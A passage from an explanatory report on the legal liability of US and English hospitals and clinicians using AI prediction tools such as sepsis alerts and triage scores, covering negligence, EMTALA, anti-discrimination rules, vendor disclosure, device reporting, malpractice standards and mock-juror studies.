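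Most trials of prediction tools would not meet these conditions. A triage score applies to everyone who arrives, including people with sprained ankles, and many patients with early sepsis can still talk and make decisions. The minimal-risk waiver is the more realistic route, and whether a trial qualifies depends on what the tool does. A board could reasonably grant the waiver for an alert that only adds a prompt to usual care, but would find it harder to grant for a score that leads nurses to make some patients wait longer.

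These rules can discourage hospitals from learning whether a tool works. A hospital that switches on a cleared alert for every patient at once, without studying its effects, needs neither board approval nor patient consent. If it switches on the same alert in a random half of its departments to publish a comparison, it needs board approval, although its patients face no more risk. A hospital can reduce the burden by giving the board a plan that includes the randomised rollout and asking for a written decision before the silent run begins.

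## What the law requires of the hospital

No American statute specifies how a hospital must test or supervise a prediction tool. The hospital's duties come from laws written for other purposes, and it can meet one duty while breaching another. Each duty has a different enforcer: injured patients sue for negligence, Medicare officials enforce the duty to screen emergency patients, a civil rights office investigates discrimination, and the FDA collects reports of deaths.

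### The hospital's own negligence

Under a doctrine called corporate negligence, a hospital can be negligent in its own right, whatever its doctors and nurses did. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court listed four duties: to use reasonable care in maintaining safe and adequate facilities and equipment, to select and retain competent physicians, to oversee everyone who practises medicine in the hospital, and to adopt and enforce adequate policies. The patient must also show that the hospital knew, or should have known, about the defect or practice that caused the harm. Other states adopt this doctrine to varying degrees, and some treat the same complaints as ordinary negligence.

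A sepsis alert is equipment that the hospital must choose and maintain, and a written policy usually determines how staff respond to it. A hospital cannot protect itself by not measuring the alert's accuracy, because a jury deciding what it "should have known" can consider what a careful hospital would have measured.

*Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024) reviewed 803 court cases and analysed 51 decisions about physical injuries from software, some of them outside health care. Poor maintenance was a recurring complaint against hospitals. In a Georgia case, a hospital had allegedly failed to update the software in a surgical microscope, and the plaintiffs could sue for ordinary negligence instead of malpractice. That can help a patient, because many states set shorter deadlines for malpractice claims, cap the damages or require an expert's certificate. A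 lawyer could make a similar complaint against a hospital that still runs the first version of Epic's sepsis model instead of the more accurate second one.

### How a lawyer would argue breach

If the hospital never tested the tool, the patient's lawyer will argue that the burden of testing was small compared with the harm it could prevent. American courts often use this comparison to decide what care was reasonable. A busy department can complete a silent run in about eight weeks, although reviewing the charts takes longer. The hospital might reply that few others run such tests. Courts consider common practice, but it is not a complete defence. In a 1932 case about tugboats without working radios, a federal appeals court held that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a reasonable precaution. FDA clearance also helps the hospital but is not conclusive, because it is based on other hospitals'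 patients.

An ignored alert can support two claims. If a nurse dismissed an alert about a patient, the claim concerns the nurse's conduct, and the hospital pays as the employer. Staff at one health system answered only 13% of alerts. If managers had reports showing a rate that low and did nothing, the hospital itself was arguably negligent, and the reports would prove that the managers knew.

Hindsight can distort claims about thresholds. Suppose the alert fires at a score of 60 and a patient who scored 58 dies of sepsis. A lower threshold would have caught this patient, but that alone does not prove carelessness, because every threshold misses someone. The patient's lawyer needs evidence of a careless choice, for example that the hospital copied its threshold from another hospital, or raised it after complaints about interruptions without counting the extra missed cases. The hospital can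 respond with the calculation it made at the time. This might show that, per 1,000 visits, a threshold of 50 would have caught two more cases but added 80 false alarms, when the department had decided to accept no more than 19 for each extra case.

The hospital's best defence is to use these records together to show that it tested the tool on its own patients, added it to usual care without removing any existing check, chose the threshold for a stated reason and acted on what monitoring found. Negligence law requires reasonable care, and a careful hospital can still have a bad outcome. But the defence fails if the hospital ignored its own plan. If it promised to pause the alert when sensitivity fell below 70%, then kept it running at 62%, the patient's lawyer can hold it to that promise. The patient must still prove that the breach caused the injury, which is often harder than proving the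 breach.

In Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024), Mello suggests that an opaque, poorly performing model may be less likely to lead to a lawsuit than a better one that is easy to understand, because lawyers would struggle to prove that the opaque model caused the harm. This is plausible for claims that the algorithm was defective, but less convincing for claims that the hospital never tested the tool, since a lawyer can prove that without understanding the model.

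Mello and Guha recommend that hospitals decide how closely to monitor a tool based on four factors: the likelihood and type of its errors, the chance that someone will catch them in time, the harm they could do, and the chance that an injured patient would win compensation. By these criteria, a triage tool needs closer monitoring than a score doctors use to plan follow-up, because the triage nurse has only a minute or two to notice a mistake. Mello and Guha also warn that failing to adopt a useful tool could eventually count against a hospital. That argument is weak for most emergency tools today, because so few have trials showing that they help.

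### Staff and contract physicians

Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for the negligence of employees acting within their jobs. If a hospital's nurse carelessly dismisses an alert, the patient can sue the hospital without proving that its managers did anything wrong.

Many emergency physicians work for staffing companies or as independent contractors, and a business is not normally liable for a contractor's negligence. Most states make an exception when the hospital appears to be the provider of care. The Illinois Supreme Court adopted this exception in *Gilbert v. Sycamore Municipal Hospital* (1993). Under it, a patient can hold the hospital liable if the hospital presented itself as providing emergency care, the patient neither knew nor should have known that the doctor was a contractor, and the patient relied on the hospital for care. Patients who arrive by ambulance have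 rarely chosen their doctor, so they can often meet these conditions easily.

Hospitals try to avoid this liability with signs and consent forms that identify the doctors as contractors. The Texas Supreme Court accepted that defence in *Baptist Memorial Hospital System v. Sampson* (1998), but other courts give less weight to a form that a frightened patient signs on arrival. Some go further and hold that a hospital cannot delegate its responsibility for emergency care.

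The contractor defence does not cover the hospital's own choices. If a contract physician relied on the absence of an alert, the hospital may escape liability for the physician's judgement, but it still has to defend the alert threshold it set and the training it offered. Contract physicians therefore need the same instruction on the tool as employees, and the hospital should be able to prove that they received it.

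### When a tool ranks an emergency patient too low

The Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act (EMTALA) of 1986 applies to any hospital that participates in Medicare and has an emergency department. The hospital must give anyone who comes there and asks for help an appropriate medical screening examination, within its capability, to find out whether the person has an emergency medical condition. If the person does, the hospital must stabilise them or arrange a proper transfer. The hospital may not delay the examination to ask about payment or insurance, so it risks violating the Act if it uses a triage model that takes insurance status as an input.

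Suppose a triage tool suggests level 4, a low priority, for a woman with chest pain who is having a heart attack. The nurse accepts it, and the woman waits. Triage only decides the order in which patients are seen, so the low rank is not itself a violation, but it does not satisfy the screening duty either. Medicare's guidance to its inspectors distinguishes triage from screening. If staff send her home without an examination because of the low score, the hospital has violated the Act.

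If a doctor examines her late, the result depends on how a court reads "appropriate". Most federal appeals courts require the hospital to give her the same screening as other patients with similar symptoms, and leave mistakes in that screening to malpractice law. If a tool ranks all such patients too low, they still get the same screening, so under this reading the error is probably not an EMTALA violation, although it could be strong evidence of negligence. This result is odd because a consistent error harms more people than an isolated one, but Congress wrote the Act mainly to stop hospitals from turning away patients who could not pay.

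An extreme delay, however, can amount to a denial of screening. The First Circuit reasoned this way in *Correa v. Hospital San Francisco* (1995), when it upheld a verdict against a Puerto Rican hospital. A woman with chest pain and dizziness had waited about two hours in the emergency department without an examination, left for her doctor's clinic, and died that day. A hospital would struggle to defend a similar delay by pointing to the software's ranking. It can reduce the risk by having a nurse reassess waiting patients at fixed intervals, whatever their score.

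Courts can also judge a hospital by its own protocol. If the protocol requires a doctor to see every patient with a sepsis alert within 15 minutes, and staff skip that step for one patient, that patient's lawyer can argue that the hospital screened them less thoroughly than others. Courts tend to forgive minor departures, but a hospital should not promise a response time that it cannot meet on a crowded night.

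Most courts apply the duty to stabilise only if the hospital actually knew about the emergency condition. An alert on the nurse's screen is weak evidence of that knowledge on its own when four alerts in five are false, but it is stronger evidence if the nurse acknowledged the alert and wrote that the patient looked septic.

The government can end a hospital's participation in Medicare and can fine it for each violation. The maximum fine is more than $130,000 for hospitals with over 100 beds and about half that for smaller ones. An injured patient has two years to sue the hospital under the Act, but cannot use the Act to sue the individual physician.

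### Finding and reducing bias under 45 CFR 92.210

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money, which includes almost every hospital. A 2024 regulation, 45 CFR 92.210, applies the prohibition to "patient care decision support tools", which include paper scores and flowcharts as well as software. McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* notes that the regulation excludes tools unrelated to clinical decisions, such as those used for staffing or scheduling. The rule therefore covers sepsis alerts and triage scores, but probably not forecasts of free beds.

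The rule also imposes two duties that have applied since May 2025 (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). A hospital has an ongoing duty to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure a protected characteristic. It must also make reasonable efforts to mitigate the risk of discrimination from each tool it identifies. Nearly every emergency prediction model uses age, so both duties apply to nearly all of them.

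What counts as reasonable depends on the hospital. The Office for Civil Rights at the Department of Health and Human Services, which enforces the rule, expects more from a large hospital with an IT department than from a small provider, according to its letter *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025). The office may also consider what was publicly known about the tool, what the developer disclosed, whether the hospital had a process for evaluating tools, and whether it used the tool as intended or customised it. A hospital that retrains a model on its own patients' data should therefore expect closer questions about bias.

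To find risks, the letter suggests reading published research, asking vendors for their input variables, and testing whether a tool's output changes when its input for a protected characteristic does. For a sepsis alert, the hospital could enter the same test patient twice, changing only the recorded sex, and compare the scores. This easy test would miss a model that never uses race but scores one racial group lower because its members tend to get blood tests later. A change in the score also doesn't prove discrimination. Older patients, for example, do have a higher risk of sepsis, and the letter acknowledges that age is more likely than race to have a sound clinical purpose and may need less mitigation. Comparing the cases the tool misses in each group, using the hospital's own records, gives better evidence.

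To reduce risks, the letter suggests written policies, staff training, audits in real use and a way for staff to override and report suspect outputs. One of its examples is the pulse oximeter, which has known errors in patients with darker skin. The hospital could train staff to check for other signs of respiratory distress before accepting a reassuring score. The example goes a little beyond the regulation, because the duty to mitigate covers only tools whose inputs measure a protected characteristic such as race, and an oximeter measures oxygen. A hospital could argue that the duty doesn't apply, but training staff costs less than arguing, and the general prohibition applies to every tool anyway.

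The letter's triage example is a crisis flowchart that screens out disabled people without assessing them individually. A triage model could make a similar mistake with a patient whose disability affects speech or resting pulse. Staff should be free to disregard the model's ranking when a patient is unlike those in the training data.

As of early December 2026, the regulation is still in force, but its enforcement is uncertain. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule that dealt with gender identity. The Federal Register notice of the decision (2026) does not list 92.210 among them and confirms that the other provisions remain in force. Before the two duties took effect, Stevens (2025) wrote in *Health AI and Nondiscrimination Due Diligence* that no court had decided whether they would survive a legal challenge. The American College of Radiology said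 that staff reorganisation and the removal of online compliance resources had made HHS's intentions less clear. PolicyRisk's *HHS Ditches Outdated Civil Rights Docs for Simpler Rules* (2026) reports that the civil rights office rescinded several guidance documents in January, so a hospital should check that the 2025 letter still stands before citing it.

In July 2026, HHS also ended liability for disparate impact under its rules for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, colour and national origin. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice harms one group more than another, whether or not anyone intended it. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) notes that HHS made the change without inviting public comment. HHS's announcement does not mention Section 1557, and its Office for Civil Rights will still treat statistical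 disparities as possible evidence of intent. But Section 1557 borrows its ban on race discrimination from Title VI, so the office now seems unlikely to pursue a hospital merely because an alert misses sepsis more often in Black patients.

The hospital should check for bias whatever the civil rights office decides to enforce. The office can still investigate, and persistent violations can cost a hospital its federal funding. Patients can also sue under section 1557, although many courts require proof of intent in race cases. Negligence liability may be the larger risk, because a hospital that knows its alert misses more cases in one group and does nothing has ignored a known danger.

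### The disclosures that vendors no longer have to make

Hospitals have been able to learn a tool's inputs through HTI-1, a federal rule issued by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of HHS that certifies electronic record software. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that over 96% of hospitals use certified software. From January 2025, developers who supplied a predictive tool in that software had to give users 31 "source attributes", often called a model card. These included the tool's intended use, training data, validation results, known risks and funding. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks, but the rule placed no requirements on hospitals.

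ONC has now repealed both requirements. Its new rule, HTI-5, appeared on 28 October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December, according to GAO's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*. The proposed version would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria (California Attorney General, 2026, letter to ONC). The final rule removes only 14, but *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) explains that it drops the model card requirement entirely, along with the duties to manage risk and keep the information up to date.

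*Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) summarises ONC's reasons for the removal: clinicians rarely opened the cards, compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. A large majority of public comments opposed the removal, and some pointed out that the cards' real readers were the hospital staff who buy tools and oversee safety. This is a good objection, since nurses aren't expected to study validation data during a shift.

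ONC's reference to the nondiscrimination rule is also partly circular, because ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) had presented the disclosures as a way to help users comply with that rule. Hospitals must still make reasonable efforts to find out whether a tool uses race or age, but the vendor of their record system will no longer have to tell them.

The repeal will matter most for alerts in the record system that the FDA has never reviewed, and least for tools like the Sepsis ImmunoScore, because the FDA's special controls already require similar disclosures in their labelling. A hospital that uses an unreviewed alert should save the current model card before 28 December and require the same disclosures in its next contract, updated whenever the model changes. Mello and Guha think hospitals are well placed to negotiate such terms because many developers are competing for their business,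 although a hospital that already depends on one record system has less leverage with that vendor.

### Accreditation guidance and telling patients

The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance on the responsible use of AI with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. It asks hospitals to:

- set up a governance structure with people responsible for AI
- protect patients' privacy and tell them about AI where appropriate
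- secure the data
- monitor quality continuously
- report AI safety events confidentially to an outside body
- assess risk and bias
- train staff

The guidance is voluntary, so a hospital does not lose accreditation by ignoring it, but it could still matter in court. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), the Illinois Supreme Court let a jury consider accreditation standards and the hospital's own bylaws as evidence of what the hospital should have done. A lawyer could use the 2025 guidance the same way. The hospital could fairly reply that voluntary advice describes good practice rather than the legal minimum, especially if it is small and lacks the staff to follow all of it. That argument is much weaker if the hospital has announced that it adopted the guidance.

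State laws on telling patients about AI vary, and many of them concern chatbots and generated text. California's AB 3030 requires a disclaimer when generative AI writes a message to a patient about clinical information and no licensed professional has reviewed it. It doesn't cover a sepsis score that only staff see. Since September 2025, Texas has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis, including recommendations based on the patient's record, to tell their patients. This requirement probably applies to sepsis alerts.

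A second Texas law, in force since January 2026, requires health care providers to disclose AI used in relation to a service or treatment by the date the service begins, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. The law builds on a duty to tell people that they are interacting with AI, so a hospital could argue that it does not cover a score calculated in the background. It would be simpler to disclose the AI in a plain sentence in the registration papers, and to give that sentence later to patients who arrive unconscious. The state attorney general enforces this law and can seek civil penalties, but patients cannot sue under it.

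In states without such a law, a patient may still object to not having been told. Mello warns, according to Stanford HAI, that patients can add a claim for breach of informed consent to a malpractice suit. That claim would be hard to make over a background alert, since informed consent usually concerns the risks of a proposed treatment. It would be more plausible if a doctor withheld a treatment mainly because of a score the patient was never told about.

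### Reporting deaths and serious injuries

Under 21 CFR part 803, a hospital must report a patient's death to the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 working days when it has information that reasonably suggests a device caused or contributed to the death, or may have done so. It must report a serious injury within the same period to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if it does not know who the manufacturer is. Reporting a malfunction that harmed nobody is voluntary. These duties cover user error and poor design as well as broken equipment. They apply to any product that is legally a device, so the hospital must report even if the vendor never sought clearance.

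When an alert misses a case of sepsis and the patient dies, it is hard to tell whether the hospital must report the death. In the 150-visit department described earlier, an alert with 80% sensitivity would miss about 27 of the 135 sepsis cases each month. If one in ten of those patients died, which is roughly the death rate among all sepsis patients in San Diego, two or three deaths a month would follow a missed alert. Most would probably not be reportable. If the doctor had already recognised the sepsis and given antibiotics, the missing alert did not contribute to the death. But if the notes show that staff stopped looking for sepsis because the score was low, the device may have contributed, and the hospital should report the death even though the tool performed as labelled.

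Someone at the hospital must therefore review each such death promptly. The 10 days start when medical staff employed by or formally affiliated with the hospital learn of information suggesting a reportable event, which can happen before the quality department hears about it. The hospital must also have written reporting procedures and keep its files on each event for two years. Failing to report is a prohibited act under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The Act also generally bars the use of a hospital's report in private lawsuits unless the hospital knew the report was false.

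A hospital that built its own tool may also have to file the reports required of a manufacturer, which cover malfunctions likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again. About half the states have separate systems for reporting serious events in hospitals, with their own definitions and deadlines.

### The file to keep

If a hospital waits until after an incident to collect evidence, some of it may no longer exist. For example, if the vendor has updated the model, it may be impossible to reproduce the patient's score. Stanford HAI reports that Mello advises hospitals to record exactly which version of the model and software they deployed. The hospital should also log each patient's inputs and score, and what staff did in response.

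Logs of human decisions can reveal errors that don't appear in accuracy reports. *Nonalgorithmic* describes Medicare's WISeR pilot, in which software helps decide whether to authorise treatments in advance. In Texas the software approved 62% of requests, and the total rose to 84% after people reviewed the rest. The reviewers therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that the software had not, or 58%. A hospital that records how often doctors override a triage score can learn in the same way whether the score is worth using.

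Hospitals often send safety reviews to a patient safety organisation, because federal law makes much of that material confidential and keeps it out of most lawsuits. But a hospital may then be unable to use the material in its own defence, so it should keep the test results, settings and policies below as ordinary business records, outside the confidential system.

| What the hospital should be able to produce | Duty it answers |
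|---|---|
| The clearance number, or the vendor's written reason for not needing one, with the labelling | Care in choosing equipment; knowing whether device reporting applies |
| The model card or equivalent disclosures, with a list of inputs | Care in choosing equipment; identifying tools under 92.210(b) |
| The silent-run report, including how reviewers decided who had sepsis | Care in choosing equipment |
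| The threshold decision, with the alternatives considered, the reasons, the date and who approved it | Adequate policies |
| Results by patient group, and what the hospital did about any gap | Mitigating bias under 92.210(c) |
| The response protocol, and training records for employees and contract physicians | Supervision of staff; defence of vicarious liability claims |
| The triage and screening policy, with the patient's times of arrival, reassessment and examination | EMTALA |
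| A dated log of model versions, settings, updates and faults | Maintenance of equipment |
| The patient's inputs, scores and alerts, with the time and content of each staff response | Defence of the individual claim; deciding whether to report |
| Monitoring reports, stopping limits and the action taken when the tool crossed one | Acting on known dangers |
| The notice given to the patient, with its date | State disclosure laws |
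| The review of the death or injury, and the report filed or the reason for not filing one | Device reporting under part 803; state event reporting |

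## When the clinician is liable

Courts still judge doctors and nurses by the standard of care, with a tool's prediction as one of the circumstances they consider. They have barely begun to decide how much weight it deserves. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) quotes an executive at The Doctors Company, a large malpractice insurer, who said there had been no documented American malpractice case in which AI was central to the claim. Such cases may still come, since lawsuits over earlier technologies took years to appear. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* cites data from Cook County, Illinois, where the first lawsuit came more than 10 years after the introduction of ultrasound, eight years after CT and four years after MRI.

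### From the 2019 framework to the 2024 restatement

*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) is the starting point for most later writers. It describes software that recommends a drug dose. The recommended dose is standard or unusual, the advice is correct or incorrect, and the doctor accepts or rejects it, which makes eight combinations. Malpractice law generally protects doctors who give standard care, so the doctor is likely to be liable in only the two where an unusual dose harms the patient. As MedTech Dive summarised the argument, doctors therefore have a reason to use AI only to confirm decisions they have already made, and patients lose the benefit when the software is better than standard practice.

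The framework fits drug doses better than emergency alerts, because a sepsis alert seldom recommends anything unorthodox. Promptly assessing a patient who may have sepsis is already standard care. The emergency doctor's main legal risk is missing a patient whom ordinary practice would have caught, and the software's output is now available as evidence.

The law has also changed since 2019. In May 2024 the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, approved its first restatement of medical malpractice law. Restatements do not bind courts, but judges often cite them. Healthcare Perspectives Blog's *A new standard of care for medical liability* (2025) quotes section 5, which defines reasonable care as what is "regarded as competent among similar medical providers in the same or similar circumstances". The traditional test was what doctors customarily do. Peters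 (2024), an adviser to the drafters, explains in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* that under the new test a jury can consider custom but does not have to follow it.

The change is smaller than it looks, because nearly half the states had already abandoned custom as the test, by Peters's count, and many others ignore it in practice. Aaron, Robertson and King (2025) caution in *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* that many courts will still rely heavily on prevailing practice for now.

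The difference could decide a case about an ignored alert. If most emergency doctors dismiss sepsis alerts without looking at the patient, as the 13% response rate at one health system suggests some staff do, a doctor who did the same has a good defence in a state that follows custom. Under the restatement, the patient's expert could still testify that competent doctors would have looked. Courts applying the restatement should also consider the resources available, which helps a crowded rural department, and any claims the provider made about its level of care, which could hurt a doctors' group that advertises AI-assisted diagnosis.

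### Declining to defer in English law

Under the English test from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if they followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords added that this opinion must have a logical basis. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that these tests create no general duty to defer to a tool just because it is more accurate on average. She would expect a doctor to justify rejecting the tool's output only if it is lawfully on the market and suits the patient, a body such as NICE has endorsed it, and the doctor can understand in clinical terms why it gave that result. The doctor would then need a reason based on evidence, not just unease.

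The endorsement condition is sensible, because nobody can audit a neural network during a shift. Berz is less persuasive when she argues that a claimant should have to show that the tool was better than the particular doctor. Her reason is that a model that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform an expert. But the English standard, as she notes, is objective and makes no allowance for below-average skill. A less skilled doctor has, if anything, more reason to take the alert seriously. Her demand for an understandable reason may also be too strict, since doctors act on blood tests whose chemistry they cannot explain, provided the tests have proved reliable.

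NEWS2 is the endorsed tool for sepsis in England, and NICE's guidance uses it to grade a patient's risk. A doctor who sends home a patient with a high NEWS2 score because an AI tool rated the risk as low has departed from that guidance and would need a good explanation. Overriding the AI tool because the NEWS2 score is high would be easy to defend.

### One patient, four outcomes

Suppose a 70-year-old woman comes to the emergency department with a temperature of 38.2°C, a fast pulse and slightly rapid breathing. She could have sepsis or a viral infection. The department's sepsis alert has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and about one in five of its alerts is correct.

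**The tool is right and the doctor follows it.** After the alert, the doctor examines the patient and starts antibiotics within the hour. If the patient recovers, she has no claim because she has suffered no harm. If she dies, her family may argue that the antibiotics came too late or were the wrong ones, and they will measure the delay from the time of the alert. The record should give the times of the alert, the examination and the first dose. It should also list the doctor's own findings, so that the decision to treat does not depend on the score alone.

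**The tool is right and the doctor overrides it.** The alert fires, but the doctor diagnoses a virus and sends the patient home. She returns the next day in septic shock. This is probably the worst of the four cases for the doctor, because the claimant can say that the doctor ignored a warning. The doctor can reply that four alerts in five are false. That is a good reason not to give antibiotics after every alert, but a one-in-five chance of a life-threatening illness still justifies a few minutes at the bedside. English courts have taken a similar view. Berz cites *Marriott v West Midlands Health Authority* (1999), in which a small chance of serious harm made it indefensible not to refer a patient.

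The doctor's position is much stronger if the doctor examined the patient in response to the alert and then disagreed with it. The record should show what counted against sepsis, such as a normal lactate result, and what the doctor planned in case that judgement was wrong, such as repeat observations after an hour and clear advice on when to come back. If the doctor clicked "dismiss" and left no note, the record looks the same as if the doctor had never examined her. If a nurse closed the alert without telling a doctor, the court will ask what a reasonable nurse would have done, and a hospital protocol that required the nurse to call a doctor will count heavily.

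**The tool is wrong and the doctor follows it.** No alert appears, the doctor is reassured and sends her home, and she has sepsis. The claimant will say that the signs were there and the doctor let the software decide. Much depends on how suspicious a reasonable doctor would already have been. If the examination suggested a 30% chance of sepsis, the lack of an alert lowers it only to about 9%:

(0.30 × 0.20) / (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.90) ≈ 0.09

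The true chance is probably higher, because the software uses the same pulse and temperature that made the doctor suspicious. Few doctors would send a patient home without further tests at that level of risk. If a patient has no particular signs and a 3% chance to begin with, the lack of an alert lowers that chance to about 0.7%, and relying on the tool is much easier to defend. If the tool carries the FDA's required warning against relying on its output alone, the warning will also help the claimant. The record should therefore show what else reassured the doctor, and that the patient was of the kind for whom the maker had validated the tool.

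A false alarm can also cause harm. If a sepsis alert fires and the doctor treats the patient for sepsis when she has a clot in the lung, the claimant will argue that the doctor stopped considering other diagnoses once the software suggested one. The doctor's best reply is a note of the other diagnoses considered and why they seemed less likely.

**The tool is wrong and the doctor overrides it.** No alert appears, but the doctor thinks the patient looks septic and treats her, and she recovers. She has no claim. If she has a severe reaction to the antibiotic, her lawyer might cite the low score as evidence that she never needed it, and the doctor would rebut that with the findings recorded in her chart.

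The reverse situation, in which the alert fires and the doctor correctly decides the patient does not have sepsis but sends her home with an undetected clot, is riskier. The claimant can argue that the alert was still a sign that something was wrong. This argument has some support, because many of COMPOSER's false alarms were for patients who were ill in some other way. The doctor should record in the note what they thought was causing the abnormal signs, not only "sepsis unlikely".

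In a department with 18 alerts a day, these notes can't be long, but one line is usually enough. Medical Economics likewise advises doctors to record why they disagreed with a suggestion. Berz explains that a court in England may draw an inference against a party that had a duty to keep a record and did not. Clinicians should also check their insurance. Some American insurers now limit cover to FDA-approved uses, which could exclude an alert the FDA never reviewed.

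### Whether a tool needs a trial first

If a patient claims that a doctor was wrong to rely on a prediction tool, the main issue is how accurate the tool was for patients like her, which good local testing can establish without a prospective trial. An emergency doctor did not choose the tool and can reasonably assume that the hospital has checked it, at least until a warning on the label or a series of missed cases gives reason for doubt. A trial would still help show whether doctors who have the tool tend to trust it too much.

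The lack of a trial is a bigger problem for a patient who claims the doctor should have relied on the tool, because she has to show that a reasonable doctor would have used or followed it. The defence can point to trials in which promising tools did not improve outcomes, such as RAPIDx AI and the trial of the children's septic-shock alert.

The law does not, however, require a tool to pass a trial before it becomes part of the standard of care. Peters quotes a Wisconsin decision that customary care "need not be scientifically tested or proven effective". He notes that about one prescription in five is for a use the regulator has not approved, usually with no supporting research. Devices have also become standard without proof of benefit. Pulse oximetry was an American standard for monitoring anaesthesia by 1990, before a randomised trial of 20,802 surgical patients, published in 1993, found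 no significant difference in overall complications or deaths.

Sepsis alerts could follow the same path, since hundreds of hospitals already have one. But clinicians may not rely on the alerts their hospitals install, and a custom of ignoring them would count against the claimant. Doctors may not yet consider AI part of the standard of care. Medical Economics describes focus groups with 18 American and European surgeons who thought it was not, although many expected it to become so. The sample was very small and included no emergency specialists.

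Professional guidelines are a more likely route. Healthcare Perspectives Blog explains that under section 6 of the restatement, following an authoritative guideline can support a finding that the doctor met the standard, but departing from one cannot establish a breach. If an emergency medicine society endorsed a sepsis alert, a doctor would gain protection by relying on it and would not lose the case just for overriding it. English courts go further and expect the doctor to explain the departure. Both approaches depend on the quality of the guideline, and Aaron and colleagues point out that the restatement does not settle how to deal with poor ones.

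Adopting a tool as standard too early can also prevent anyone from finding out whether it works. Peters gives the example of radical mastectomy, which surgeons believed in so firmly that they blocked trials for decades while thousands of women had a disfiguring operation that did not help them. An alert is far less drastic, but once doctors are legally expected to use it, a hospital would find it hard to justify a trial in which half the departments do not.

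### What mock jurors decided

Researchers have almost no verdicts to study, so they have asked members of the public to judge hypothetical cases. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested the predictions of Price and colleagues on American adults. Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted an AI system. The system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that dose, and the doctor either accepted the advice or gave the other dose. The patient suffered harm in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

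*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) reports a repeat of the experiment in 2023 and 2024 that added participants from Germany, where judges rely mainly on court-appointed medical experts. Higher ratings in the table mean a lower risk of liability.

| AI advice and doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 (1,356) | US adults, 2023 (1,202) | German physicians (248) | German adults (1,358) |
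|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

Participants gave doctors credit both for providing standard care and for following the AI. Doctors who accepted an unusual dose were judged about as favorably as those who refused it, or slightly more so, which contradicts the expectation that following unorthodox advice would increase their liability. Tacconelli and colleagues found the same pattern in their American results and present them as a successful replication. But the gap between accepting and rejecting standard advice shrank from 1.9 points to 0.7, so the penalty for rejecting the AI looks much weaker than it did in 2020. In the first experiment, Tobia and colleagues excluded about a third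 of those who completed it, mostly for failing comprehension checks, which left 401 people in one group and 284 in another. They got similar results when they included everyone.

The radiology experiments are closer to emergency care because they concern a missed diagnosis. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one, led by Michael Bernstein, with more than 1,300 participants. In one of its two cases, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. When AI was not mentioned, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient. That share was 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it.

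Participants were more lenient toward the clinician when they learned the AI's error rates. When the AI had also missed the bleed and participants learned how often its negative results were wrong, only a third sided with the patient. A defendant in a sepsis case would therefore want the jury to hear that four alerts in five are false. Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on the research, says in AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) that simple figures such as false positive rates can strongly influence jurors.

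Bernstein's team then tested whether it matters when the radiologist sees the AI result. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a 50-year-old emergency patient whose brain bleed the AI flagged and the radiologist missed. The patient received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered permanent brain damage. About 75% of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI result already visible, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it. The lower figure was close to the result with no AI in the earlier experiment.

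Participants may have given the radiologist credit for looking twice. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests instead that a single reading may look like passive deference to the AI, but this seems less likely because the radiologist had overruled the AI. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a double reading would also help when the AI misses the problem.

An emergency department would find it hard to copy this method. Doctors can write down a first impression before opening a score, as they did in the MARS-ED trial. But a sepsis alert is most useful for a patient nobody is worried about yet, so hiding it until a doctor has formed an opinion would defeat its purpose.

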